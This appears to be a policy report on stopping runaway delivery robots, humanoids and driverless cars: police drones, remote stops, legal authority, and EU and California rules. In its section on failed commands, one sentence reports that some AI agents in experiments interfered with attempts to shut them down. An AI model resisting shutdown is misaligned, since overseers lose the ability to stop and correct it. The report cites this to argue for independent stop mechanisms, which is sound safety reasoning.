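An officer can walk beside the pavement robot while phoning its operator. If the robot has a 100-metre start, a jogging officer gains 100 metres a minute and catches it in one minute, during which it travels another 100 metres. Officers will rarely have trouble catching the robot, but they still have to decide whether to touch it.

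The road-going robot pulls away from the same officer by about 330 metres every minute. Even a fit officer sprinting at 20 km/h in uniform and body armour would fall behind, and could not hold that speed for long. An officer on foot can help most by noting the time, the direction and any number on the robot, then radioing ahead so someone else can meet it. A bicycle or patrol car could keep up with it in light traffic.

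The difference matters even more once everyone has lost sight of the robot. After five minutes, the pavement robot could be anywhere within 500 metres and the road-going robot anywhere within 2.7 kilometres, which makes the road-going robot's search area about 28 times as large. Streets, walls and kerbs rule out much of both areas. A few officers could plausibly search the smaller one on foot, but they would need help from the air or from the company to search the larger.

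### Police drones as trackers

Many American police forces can now send a camera drone to an emergency call ahead of officers, an arrangement called "drone as first responder". The drone waits in a charging box, often on a roof. A retired officer from Campbell, California, explained in the FAA's *Drone Debrief* that when a call comes in, the box opens and the drone flies a pre-programmed route to the address. A pilot at the police station watches the video and can take over the search. In Pearland, Texas, drones arrive three to six minutes before officers. New York's drones can reach any part of Central Park in less than two minutes.

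Dot can travel a kilometre in two minutes, so the pilot will usually need a newer position than the one the caller gave. Once a drone has found a robot, it can follow almost any model that stays outdoors and in view. An infrared camera helps at night because motors and batteries give off heat. The pilot may lose the robot under trees, in a tunnel or in a multi-storey car park. Small drones tend to need a fresh battery after about half an hour, so a second drone may have to take over.

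The drone can also help identify the machine. Software can read number plates in drone footage, according to EFF, a digital-rights group that considers this a threat to privacy. A driverless car's plate would lead police to its registered owner while the car was still moving.

American pilots normally have to keep a drone in sight, so police need a waiver from the FAA to fly one across a city. The FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2025) describes the two usual versions. About 87% of applicants take the simpler one, which generally keeps the drone below 200 feet (61 metres), where few crewed aircraft fly. In uncontrolled airspace, it may go higher when close to a building or other obstruction. The other allows flights up to 400 feet but requires equipment that detects other aircraft. *What a Drone-as-First-Responder Waiver Requires,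 Section by Section* (Unmanned Aerial Online, September 2026) gives the same limits.

Neither version sets a maximum distance from the pilot, though detection equipment may impose one. Police may fly at night with an anti-collision light. Except in a life-threatening emergency, they may fly over people only if the drone meets extra safety requirements, such as a parachute on heavier models. According to an FAA guide (2025), a similar waiver permits speeds of up to 100 mph (160 km/h), so a road-going robot is unlikely to outrun a police drone.

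The FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue a general rule for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, which might let some operators fly without the waiver. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still under review four days before the deadline. The EU's aviation rules exclude police flights, so each member state sets its own limits.

The number of American waivers has grown quickly. The FAA granted 976 between 2018 and April 2025, when it simplified the process, and another 410 in the next two months. By February 2026, more than 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies had received one under the new process, by EFF's count. An agency with a waiver does not necessarily have a drone ready to launch. CJTTEC, a centre that evaluates technology for the criminal justice system, estimated that 1,700 agencies used drones but that only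 several dozen had a first-responder programme, though it said nobody knew exactly how many. The University of Virginia's *How Drones Are Transforming Public Safety Operations* puts the number of public-safety drone programmes of all kinds at more than 7,000. These estimates probably differ in date and in what they include, so a caller cannot easily know whether the local force could send a drone.

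State law may restrict how police use the drone. Florida, Illinois and Virginia generally require police to get a warrant before they gather evidence with a drone, with exceptions for emergencies. Florida's exception covers imminent danger to life or serious damage to property, which should include a heavy robot loose in traffic. Police would find it harder to justify following a harmless robot into somebody's back garden. California instead requires police to give public notice before they acquire drones and to report on their use every year.

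Virginia bans police from using weaponised drones. North Dakota bans only lethal weapons on police drones. Federal law forbids anyone to fly a drone carrying a dangerous weapon without the FAA's permission. Even where the weapon is legal, an officer firing from a drone at a moving robot in a busy street could easily hit a bystander, or damage the robot's steering without stopping it.

An unarmed police drone has few ways to stop a robot on the ground. It is too light to hold back a machine that may weigh many times as much, and landing in front of the robot won't work if its obstacle sensors have failed, as they may have. Police drones today mostly carry cameras, lights and loudspeakers, although *Policing Police Robots*, a law review article, imagines police robots that could halt a speeding car. The loudspeaker may be the drone's most useful equipment, because the pilot can use it to tell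 people to get out of the way. Somebody else has to stop the robot, either from the ground or over its network connection.

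## Stopping it remotely: the operator, the owner and the manufacturer

Most commercial robots can be stopped in several ways, from a button on the casing to a software update from the manufacturer. The button halts one machine in a fraction of a second, while an update can disable every robot of a model but may take days.

### From the button to the software update

Anyone within reach can press an emergency stop, if the robot has one. A well-designed button cuts the drive power without relying on the route-planning software, so it works even if that software has crashed. It doesn't help if people can't find it or can't safely get close. American state laws on delivery robots commonly require brakes but usually not a button for the public. A button might have helped at Arizona State University. 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered Promo Codes to Apologize*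 describes a police report that a Starship delivery robot there knocked an employee over, then reversed towards her while she was still on the ground.

A pause command from the operator travels over the mobile network and normally takes effect within a second or two. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and a supervisor may be watching several robots. At top speed, DoorDash's Dot travels about nine metres for every second of delay before it starts to brake. Supervisors also make mistakes. In 2022, a Serve Robotics machine crossed a police cordon in Los Angeles. The company told Gizmodo this happened because the supervisor believed officers were waving the robot through. Serve's normal procedure was to take another route.

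Some robots stop automatically if they lose the link to their control station. The station sends a short signal several times a second, and the robot brakes if none arrives within a set time. A limit of half a second may stop the robot at every brief loss of signal, possibly in the middle of a road, while a limit of several seconds may let a fast robot travel far before it brakes. Designers of self-driving robots may prefer the machine to finish crossing the road and then find a safe place to stop. These safeguards don't work if the brakes have failed or the fault is in the software that times the signals.

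A geofence is a boundary that the operator draws on the robot's map. The robot stops or turns back when it calculates that it has reached the boundary. It reacts almost at once, but its position estimate can be wrong by tens of metres among tall buildings, and an attacker can jam or fake satellite signals. The operator can draw a new boundary around an emergency if somebody reports it and the robot is online to receive the change.

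Whoever runs the fleet system, often the manufacturer, can also revoke the digital credentials that a robot or its user needs to log in. This is useful against a thief or a customer misusing a rented robot. The company can revoke credentials in seconds, but this may have no effect until the robot next checks them. A hijacker using short-range radio may not need them. Revoking the wrong credentials could also lock out an operator who was about to pause the robot.

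A disabling software update is the slowest method. Each robot has to download the update, install it and restart, and many do this only while parked or charging. A robot that its owner keeps offline, or whose software somebody has replaced, won't receive it. An update can keep a robot from setting off again, or correct the same fault across a whole model as part of a recall, but it is too slow to stop a robot already heading for a crowd.

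### Chandler: a robot stopped in the wrong place

On 15 June 2026 a police SWAT team surrounded a house in Chandler, Arizona, while investigating a weapons incident. Dot, DoorDash's delivery robot, was making a delivery nearby. *Food Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation* reports that officers told Dot to turn round, but it kept moving towards their perimeter. The legal writer Natalie Moritz quotes a DoorDash statement that the robot stopped and waited. The two accounts could both be true if Dot kept moving for a while before it stopped.

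Libertatea's *Scenă ireală în SUA* fits that sequence. The officers stopped trying to move the robot, Dot, so they could concentrate on the suspect. Dot stood still while they set off an explosive charge at a window and the suspect came out. Afterwards a DoorDash employee arrived with a truck, took manual control and guided the robot to the loading ramp. The robot hurt nobody.

A remote stop would not have helped the officers, because Dot had already stopped. They needed somebody to drive it away, and it is unclear whether anyone could have done that remotely. *Meet Dot* (Klebanov, 2025) reported that the robot had no remote operation and that DoorDash would send field staff instead. DoorDash now describes remote operators who can "step in to assist", with a local team for problems they can't solve. Assisting might mean steering the robot, or only approving a route that its software proposes.

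DoorDash has also described two-way communication on its robots and training for police, according to Raincross Gazette's *DoorDash Brings Autonomous Delivery Robot to Riverside Streets*. The reports from Chandler do not mention officers using the two-way communication. Walking up to a robot to talk to a call centre is dangerous when an armed suspect may be watching from a window.

A temporary geographic limit would have been more useful. Police may not want to tell a delivery company about a raid in advance, but once they have closed a street, they can send the company the boundaries of the closure without revealing much.

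### Chicago: nobody pressed pause

Nasir, a Serve delivery robot, broke a Chicago bus shelter on 22 March 2026. The company said that all three of the robot's sensor systems failed to detect the glass at the same time (Chicago Sun-Times, *Delivery robot apologizes in new bus shelter ad after shattering glass*, 2026). Serve's robots largely drive themselves, and people step in when necessary. The company told CBS News that its team began cleaning up "as soon as we learned about the incident", which suggests that nobody foresaw the crash.

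Burnett, the local alderman, called for consistent monitoring, but that alone might not have prevented the crash. Coco Robotics has a person monitoring each of its robots at all times, yet one of the robots broke another Chicago bus shelter on 24 March (GRASP Lab, *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*). Coco's robots travel at only about 5 mph (8 km/h), but a supervisor who first notices the glass when the robot is two metres from it has less than a second to react.

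Nasir stayed put when the glass shattered, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Video shows delivery robot crash into CTA bus shelter in West Town* (2026). A second video, described in Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, shows it slowly leaving with shards falling off its lid. It is unclear whether its software or a person moved it. A robot that has just hit something it failed to detect should normally wait for a person to check it, because it could next fail to detect a pedestrian.

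The city made both companies responsible for the repair costs, and the shelters had new glass by the morning after the second crash. Serve said it had improved how its software interprets glass and was updating its next hardware. It also bought an advertisement at the repaired shelter with the words "Nasir is sorry". The robots operate under a trial that continues until May 2027.

### Who has the right to send the command

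Owners may stop their own robots, and they normally let the operator do so too. But an owner who deliberately halts a robot on a level crossing could be liable for a resulting collision, and a leasing company that stops a robot during a paid-up lease may be in breach of contract.

A manufacturer usually has no property rights in a robot it has sold, even if it controls the only working remote stop. To use that stop, it needs a contract term allowing it, the owner's consent or a legal order. Without one, an American owner could sue for trespass to chattels (wrongful interference with movable property). The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also makes it a crime to send a command that intentionally damages a computer without authorisation, and damage includes making a system unavailable. EU law requires member states to criminalise serious interference with computer systems without right.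 A manufacturer with permission to install updates would argue that it had authorisation, but permission to send "security updates" might not cover immobilising the robot.

Even a contract term that explicitly allows remote shutdown can be unenforceable. In 2022 Germany's Federal Court of Justice struck down a standard term that let a company remotely block the charging of a leased car battery after ending the contract, because the term put consumers at an unfair disadvantage. That term protected the company's financial interests, and one limited to imminent danger to people should be much easier to defend.

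If there is no such term and a 350-pound (159 kg) robot is heading for a school gate, the manufacturer should stop it and rely on the defence of necessity. An owner's claim for an interrupted delivery would be small compared with the claim an injured child might bring against the manufacturer for failing to act.

Since 2009, General Motors has offered a remote service for stolen cars. After the owner reports the theft and police confirm that they have the car in sight, company staff send a command that gradually slows it. Robot manufacturers could write a similar procedure into their contracts and ask owners to consent at the time of sale.

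### When police can compel a remote stop

Police can ask a company to stop a robot remotely, and most companies would probably agree quickly. Compelling a company that refuses is harder, because no general American statute lets an officer order a manufacturer to halt a robot remotely. State traffic laws commonly make it an offence to disobey an officer directing traffic. These laws might apply to a remote operator who hears the order and ignores it, but they apply less clearly to a manufacturer in another state that isn't operating the robot.

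Under the All Writs Act of 1789, a federal court can order a company to help carry out a warrant. The FBI relied on this law in 2016 when it tried to make Apple help unlock a phone. An order requires a judge and an existing case, so it suits a robot that somebody keeps misusing better than one that must be stopped immediately.

Companies' procedures for police requests may not cover stopping a robot. DoorDash's *Guidelines for Data Requests by U.S. Law Enforcement* cover disclosing information, normally in response to a subpoena, court order or warrant, with an exception for danger of death or serious injury. The company's *DD External LERT Policy* generally requires a search warrant for GPS location. These rules seem designed to protect customers and couriers, so they probably don't prevent DoorDash from telling police where its own robot is. Police who want the robot halted need the company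 to act, not just disclose information, and a phone number is more useful to them for that than a request form.

Cities have some leverage through permits. Fremont, California, can revoke Dot's permit at any time over a safety issue, according to the City of Fremont's *DoorDash Delivery Robots*. Under LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines*, Los Angeles can change its permit terms at its sole discretion, and a company that objects can only give up the permit. Revoking a permit doesn't halt a robot already on the street. A city would do better to require from the start that companies stop a robot remotely within a set time when police request it. California has a similar deadline for driverless cars, giving companies two minutes to direct them away from an emergency.

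Under the police laws of the German states, officers can order the owner of a dangerous object, or whoever actually controls it, to remove the danger. If the danger is serious and imminent and nothing else will work, they can also order someone who isn't responsible for the danger to help. That could include a manufacturer with the only working remote stop, although a company with no presence in Germany might ignore the order.

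### What the EU will require from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, sets requirements for emergency stops and remote supervision. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). It covers delivery robots and most other ground robots, but not ordinary road vehicles or aircraft. Manufacturers don't have to refit robots they sold lawfully under the old directive. The United States has no comparable federal rule for robots on the pavement.

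An amendment in July 2026 left the date unchanged, as a note from the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms. The amendment moves the EU's requirements for high-risk AI in machines into the Machinery Regulation through a further act, due by August 2028. Industry groups had asked for the cybersecurity provisions to be delayed, in CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026).

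The text adopted by the Council of the European Union (2023) requires machinery to have at least one emergency stop that people can recognise and reach quickly, unless a stop would not reduce the risk. The stop must work in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine. However, the section with these rules "does not apply to the travelling function", meaning the machine's movement from place to place. A delivery robot could apparently comply without an emergency stop for its wheels if it met separate braking rules.

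A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically and immediately if its driver loses control, it receives a stop signal, it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or no validation signal arrives within a set time. An autonomous machine must either work inside a protected enclosure or detect people, animals and obstacles nearby, and some machines will need both. If the machine's software can change its own behaviour, the control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, which makes something like a geographic limit a legal requirement.

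Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must also have a supervisory function that lets a remote supervisor receive information and alerts, stop or start the machine, and move it to a safe position. The police in Chandler needed the last of these. The machine must not be able to operate while the function is inactive.

The supervisor's commands are allowed to work only while that person can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly. This sensibly prevents anyone from restarting a robot they can't see. Read literally, it would also block the stop command when the camera fails, which is when a supervisor has most reason to use it. The ban on operating without supervision should cover this case, but only if manufacturers design the robot to treat the loss of the camera picture as a loss of supervision.

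### Humanoids, which may fall when the power is cut

Cutting the power is usually a safe way to stop a wheeled robot on level ground. A two-legged robot keeps its balance by constantly adjusting its motors, so it may topple when they lose power, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. Ideally it would kneel or sit down before the motors switched off. The Machinery Regulation leaves room for this by allowing an emergency stop to trigger "safeguard movements" where necessary. But a controlled crouch takes time and relies on sensors and motors that may be causing the problem. If a humanoid is thrashing about, it may be better to move people back, cut the power and let it fall.

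Standards for robots that need active control to stay upright are still incomplete. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is developing one, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which had reached the committee draft stage by mid-2026. According to BSI, the British standards body, the existing standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, and the one for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving around. DIN, the German standards body, lists the draft as a planned European standard too. The new standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it won't cover robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely.

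A humanoid in a shop, home or street would instead come under the revised standard described in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, which was in final approval by mid-2026. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee criticises the revision for identifying hazards without setting limits or proposing test methods. Without a common test, one manufacturer could count a slow crouch as an emergency stop while another cut the power, and a police officer would not know which to expect. China is the only country with a complete national standard specifically for humanoids, according to Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations*.

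### When the command does not get through

A robot in a tunnel or an underground car park may lose its connection, and a network failure can cut off a whole fleet. The operator then has to rely on the robot's automatic stop and send somebody to its last reported position. If the robot is designed to keep operating without a connection, that person needs to know where its stop button is.

The manufacturer's channel is a more serious weakness, because a hacker who takes it over may be able to start or steer every connected robot. In 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree's Go1 robot dog contained an undocumented remote-access service, which anyone with the right key could use to reach dogs that were online. A manufacturer can reduce the danger by requiring two people to approve any command to the whole fleet. The Machinery Regulation requires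 control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks, and machines to record evidence of software tampering, which helps investigators afterwards. The most dependable way to stop a robot during an attack is one that doesn't use the network.

A manufacturer may also go out of business. When the American company Embodied announced in December 2024 that it was closing, it warned that its children's robot, Moxie, would stop working because it depended on the company's servers. This was sad for the children but not dangerous, whereas a self-driving delivery robot might keep going after its manufacturer closed, with nobody left to send a stop command or fix a security flaw. Buyers can guard against this by insisting on a remote stop that they control themselves, or on a contract that releases the software and keys to them if the manufacturer fails.

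Stopping a robot may not stop the software that controls it. Some robots take instructions from a program on a distant server. That program can keep running after somebody presses the stop button, and it may send new commands when the robot restarts. It may also be controlling other robots. In experiments, some AI agents have interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is a good reason to keep the stop mechanism separate from the software it is meant to halt. Before anyone switches the robot back on, the operator should suspend the program on the server and cancel its credentials.

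## Stopping a driverless car

Police can usually stop a driverless car by driving behind it with their lights flashing. But this relies on the car's sensors and software, which may have failed. If the car doesn't respond, the officer has to call the company and reach an employee who can halt it remotely. California now sets a deadline for the company to answer that call, but not for stopping the car.

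### How a stop is supposed to work

Waymo had driverless cars in 11 American cities by July 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). Waymo's guide for police and fire crews, *First Responders*, explains that the car recognises emergency vehicles by their appearance, sirens and lights. If one comes up behind with its lights flashing, the car should pull over once it finds a safe place to stop.

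The software first has to work out whether the officer wants to stop the car or pass it. Ford engineers studied this problem by riding with a Michigan state trooper in 2018. The best cue they found was how long the police car stayed behind a vehicle, according to Insurance Journal's *How to Get Autonomous Cars to Pull Over for Police* (2019). Observing this takes time, so even a car that is working properly may not pull over at once.

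The car should end up in a minimal risk condition. The definition in California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* requires a "stable, stopped condition" but doesn't mention the kerb, so a car that stops in a traffic lane may meet it and still block an ambulance.

Next, the officer needs to speak to the company. A stopped Waymo can unlock its doors and lower its windows so that an employee can talk to the officer through the car. Atlanta's police order on such stops, in effect since May 2025, also tells officers to call Waymo's 24-hour hotline, according to Hoodline's *Atlanta Cops Get Six-Page Playbook for Reining In Waymo Robotaxis* (2026). The officer should ask the employee to immobilise the car before anyone walks in front of it.

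The employee may not be able to drive the car. California's rules distinguish a remote driver, who steers and brakes in real time, from a remote assistant, who can only advise the car, give it a new goal or tell it to stop safely. In early 2019 Waymo's staff could reroute a car but not take direct control of it. US Senator Markey (2026) told the federal safety regulator that companies' policies and qualifications for remote assistants "vary widely".

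If nothing is wrong, the employee releases the car and it drives on. If the car is in the way, the employee can direct it elsewhere, or let an officer drive it if it has a steering wheel and pedals. Otherwise the company has to send somebody, or a tow truck has to take it away. Companies' plans for first responders in California must explain how to remove the vehicle from the road, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech.

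### Three stops in California

The first of these stops involved a car with a man at the wheel. Early one morning in November 2018, a California Highway Patrol officer saw a Tesla doing 70 mph (113 km/h) on Route 101 south of San Francisco, passing exit after exit with its turn signal on. The man's head was slumped, and he did not react to lights or sirens. The officer guessed that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was driving.

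The officer called for another patrol car. Once it was holding back traffic behind the Tesla, the first officer pulled in front and gradually slowed down, according to a Los Angeles Times account in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Tesla Driver Falls Asleep, Autopilot Keeps Driving*. Autopilot slowed the Tesla to avoid hitting the patrol car until both cars had stopped. Insurance Journal estimated that the Tesla had covered about 10 miles without human help, a distance that takes more than eight minutes at 70 mph. The driver failed a sobriety test and faced a charge of driving under the influence.

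The officers had never trained for this. The method worked because the Tesla's forward sensors were functioning and it stayed in its lane. A modern robotaxi might overtake a slow patrol car, so police would have to block the next lane too. A car that failed to detect the patrol car ahead would hit it.

In April 2022, San Francisco police stopped a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, because its headlights were off. An officer walked up to the window and found nobody inside. As the officer stepped away, the car drove across the junction, then pulled over further along the street and put on its hazard lights. Cruise said the car had yielded to the police vehicle and then moved to the nearest safe place for the stop, as intended. The police issued no ticket.

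ABA Journal's *Are driverless car searches constitutional?* describes the officers in a video of police trying to stop a driverless car as confused, which is understandable. A human driver who drove away while an officer was at the car would probably be in serious trouble. If Cruise's explanation is right, the software treated yielding and pulling over as two separate steps, and the officer approached between them. Nobody was hurt, but an officer standing in front of the car could have been.

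In September 2025 police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a driverless Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of them. It pulled over without trouble. The officers could not write a ticket, because in California a ticket for a moving offence went to the driver and the car had none. The department reported the fault to Waymo and let the car go.

### California's rules since July 2026

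California had already passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024 to deal with this problem, but its main provisions did not take effect until 1 July 2026. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the detailed regulations on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice must give the alleged offence, date, time, place and number plate, and confirm that the autonomous system was engaged. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves it with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company representative. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or 24 hours if the officer has marked the car's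 behaviour as dangerous. It isn't obvious when a company has received a notice left in an empty car, and so when the deadline starts.

The San Bruno officers could now issue a notice for the U-turn, but it would carry no fine. The notice also creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can dispute it, according to Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*. It is still useful as evidence, because the DMV can follow up by demanding sensor data and video. Several notices about the same manoeuvre would also be hard for a company to dismiss as a single glitch.

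Companies must also keep a dedicated phone line open for emergency officials whenever their cars are on public roads. A person who knows what the cars are doing must answer within 30 seconds. Each car must also carry a two-way voice device, which has the same time limit but which an officer can use only when close to the car.

The statute, as published by FindLaw, requires the person who answers to have "the ability to immobilize" the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The text does not say that the company must use this ability when police ask. A court would probably expect it to do so when the request is reasonable, since the provision would otherwise do little. If the car has an override that lets somebody on the scene move it, police and firefighters must have access to the override and the company must train them to use it.

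The statute exempts commercial vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more from the rules on voice devices and overrides, unless they carry passengers. The phone line requirement still applies to the exempt vehicles, and the DMV may write separate requirements for them. The exemption is odd because a runaway lorry can do far more damage than a taxi, yet an officer beside it has fewer guaranteed ways to stop it.

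The other deadline applies when a police officer, firefighter or dispatcher sends a company an "emergency geofencing message," which identifies a place its cars must leave or avoid. The company must issue that direction to its fleet within two minutes. The law sets no time by which the cars must be gone, although news reports and officials sometimes describe the rule as two minutes to clear the area. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV reworded its definition of an avoidance area to match the statute after commenters complained that the draft went further than the law.

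An agency also has to set this up beforehand. Once an official gives notice that they want to send such messages, a company has 30 business days to explain how. A small police force that has never given notice would have to phone instead.

The DMV controls companies mainly through their permits. It can limit the number of cars, the area, the roads or the hours, or require a person in each car. It normally gives 30 days' notice before restricting or suspending a permit, but can act immediately if there is an imminent hazard, meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. If the company asks for a hearing, the DMV must hold it within 21 days, but an immediate order stays in force in the meantime. The DMV used similar, earlier powers to suspend Cruise's driverless permits in 2023. A suspension can keep a company's other cars off the road, but it does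 not physically stop a car that an officer is already dealing with.

Companies must also report cases in which a car gets stuck in traffic. They must state how long the car was stuck, how somebody moved it, and whether it was on railway tracks or blocking an emergency vehicle. Companies with permits for commercial service report quarterly, and those testing driverless cars report monthly. In a year or two, these reports should show fairly well how long police actually wait.

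### How far a car travels before anyone answers

The deadlines matter more for a car that won't stop than for a parked one. The table shows how far a car travels in each period at a steady speed.

| Speed | In 30 seconds | In 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 335 m | 1.3 km |
| 45 mph (72 km/h) | about 600 m | 2.4 km |
| 65 mph (105 km/h) | about 870 m | 3.5 km |

A car at 25 mph can therefore pass several junctions before anybody has to answer the phone. The officer must then say which car it is and what is wrong, and the employee has to find it and send a command. If this takes another 30 seconds, the car will have gone about 670 metres in total. Gentle braking from that speed adds only about 20 metres, so the car covers almost all of its stopping distance during the phone call.

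California sets time limits for answering a call and for sending a direction to the fleet, but not for halting a moving car, so a company could meet both limits while its car drove through a crowd. A deadline for stopping would be harder to write, because the safest place to stop may be some way ahead and a car that has lost its connection cannot receive the command. But the state could at least require the employee to send a stop command within a few seconds of a justified request, and require a disconnected car to stop on its own.

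For now, an officer following a car that doesn't stop for police lights should have the dispatcher make the phone call. If the car still brakes for other traffic, the method that stopped the Tesla may be quicker.

### Cars that get in the way of emergency crews

So far, robotaxis have caused emergency crews more trouble by stopping in the wrong place or driving into places they should avoid than by racing away. EMS1 reported that a Waymo in Los Angeles drove through a junction police had blocked and passed officers holding a suspect at gunpoint. The officers shouted commands to direct it out, and nobody was hurt.

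In a letter dated 8 July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders (NHTSA 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, denied that such scenes were rare "edge cases" and called the failure a functional insufficiency. Axios thought Waymo was the obvious target, though the letter does not name it.

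Engineers had foreseen this problem. In 2019, Zachary Doerzaph of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute told Insurance Journal that getting cars to pull over for sirens was fairly easy, but getting them to recognise police and firefighters outside their vehicles was hard. He pointed out that there are thousands of crash sites and construction zones at any moment. Waymo's cars could already handle some of these situations. That January, one stopped at a dead traffic light in Tempe, Arizona, and drove on when a police officer waved it through.

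The federal letter called developers to meetings by the end of July and threatened enforcement against those that did not deal with significant safety problems. It created no new duty and set no deadline for a fix. NHTSA can push companies into recalls, as it has with Waymo, but it has no officer at the scene and no hotline to a particular car. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, said the agency was also drafting safety guidance and developing national performance standards, which might eventually cover behaviour around emergency crews.

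California's legislature went further in 2026, when it passed Senate Bill 1246 and sent it to the governor, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese. The bill mainly covers what happens when remote help fails. If a fault affects a whole fleet and may create a hazard, the company would have to tell local emergency dispatchers immediately where its cars are. It would also have to send "local incident technicians", where appropriate, to cars it cannot recover remotely. These measures would have helped in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut left Waymo cars standing at dark traffic lights.

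The DMV would have until July 2028 to set reasonable response times for the technicians, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246*. The bill would also require companies to ensure that first responders can have a car disabled, on the spot or remotely, which is closer to a duty than the present wording. Companies would face penalties, planned from 2028, when a car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes in an emergency. Cal Cities' *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026) supports the bill on behalf of local governments, whose crews currently may have to deal with a stalled car themselves.

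Half an hour is a long time for a fire engine to wait behind a robotaxi on the way to a house fire. An earlier version of the bill was stricter, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *SB 1246*. It gave companies five minutes to move a commercial driverless car that was blocking a lane if the car could still drive, and 30 minutes if it needed a tow truck or staff on site. That distinction makes sense because a company can move a working car with just a command.

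### Should police be able to stop the car themselves?

Police could avoid the delay on the phone if they could send the stop command directly. In her 2019 essay *Automated Seizures*, the law professor Elizabeth Joh examined how traffic stops would change if they became remote and automatic. An officer who suspects an offence can now compel a driver to halt, but with connected cars, police might not need to pursue anyone. Joh noted that some people already considered remote stops a desirable policing tool, and she wanted the legal and policy questions considered before the technology became common.

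With a remote stop, nobody has to chase the car and no officer has to stand beside a motorway. Woods (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Police De-Escalation*, argued more broadly that driverless cars would lead to fewer traffic stops and fewer that turn violent. A direct command to a runaway car could eliminate most of those 670 metres.

A stop is a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, whether police use a siren or a remote command. Police can make only a limited number of ordinary stops because each takes up an officer's time, but a remote command takes almost no effort and could halt every car in a neighbourhood. The Supreme Court has allowed brief checkpoints for drunk driving, but in 2000 it struck down checkpoints for drugs because they served general crime control. Tracy Hresko Pearl, in *The Fourth Amendment in the Age of Autonomous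 Vehicles*, expects courts to be very sceptical of checkpoints for driverless cars for the same reason.

States could try to get around this by requiring owners to consent to stops in advance, as drivers already do with breath tests. Pearl doubts that courts would accept blanket consent to searches, but thinks states would have a better chance with consent limited to something like a brief stop.

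Pearl also cites Joh's worry that driverless cars could at first make enforcement more unequal. Richer people will probably buy them first, so police attention would fall even more on people who still drive themselves. Pearl expects this effect to fade as driverless cars become more common.

These objections are much weaker when a car is an immediate danger. An officer who sees an empty car run red lights has an obvious reason to stop it. The San Bruno U-turn and the federal letter suggest that police will have plenty of cause to stop driverless cars for some time, although Pearl predicted that fully autonomous cars would obey traffic laws almost perfectly and give police little cause to stop them. Stopping an empty car also detains nobody, although it still interferes with the owner's property.

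Deciding when police may stop a driverless car is harder if it has a passenger. Slashdot's *When Should Cops Be Allowed To Take Control of Self-Driving Cars?* relays questions from the journalist Will Oremus about whether an officer could stop a car because of suspicions about the passenger, and whether the passenger could override the command. A law could sensibly allow police to stop a car remotely without a warrant, and with no passenger override, when the car itself is dangerous. It could require much more before police used the same command to catch somebody. Each command should leave a record of who sent it and why, so that others can check whether police are following these rules.

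The security objection is harder to answer. Brian Contos, a security executive, argued in Lifewire's *Police Controlling Your Autonomous Car Could Add Security Risks, Experts Say* that unauthorized people would eventually gain access to remote controls meant for police. He thought manufacturers should not install the technology, even switched off. The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies, and a password stolen from any one of them could let a criminal stop cars in fast traffic.

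Robotaxi companies can no longer leave out remote-stop technology, since California requires them to be able to immobilise their cars. Without it, nobody could stop a faulty car remotely. The remaining choice is whether the company or the police send the command. A company employee can see through the car's cameras that it is on a level crossing, which a distant police dispatcher might not know. Fewer people also need passwords if only the company can send the command. But the company's phone lines may be busy in a citywide emergency, its own systems may be under attack, and a criminal can phone and pretend to be a police officer.

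California's arrangement seems better than giving every police force its own stop button, as long as companies answer promptly and can reliably check who is calling. The case is stronger for a short-range device that lets an officer stop only the car in front. The device would still need protection against copying, but a thief could not use it to stop a whole fleet from another country.

### Lighter rules in Georgia, and Britain's new law

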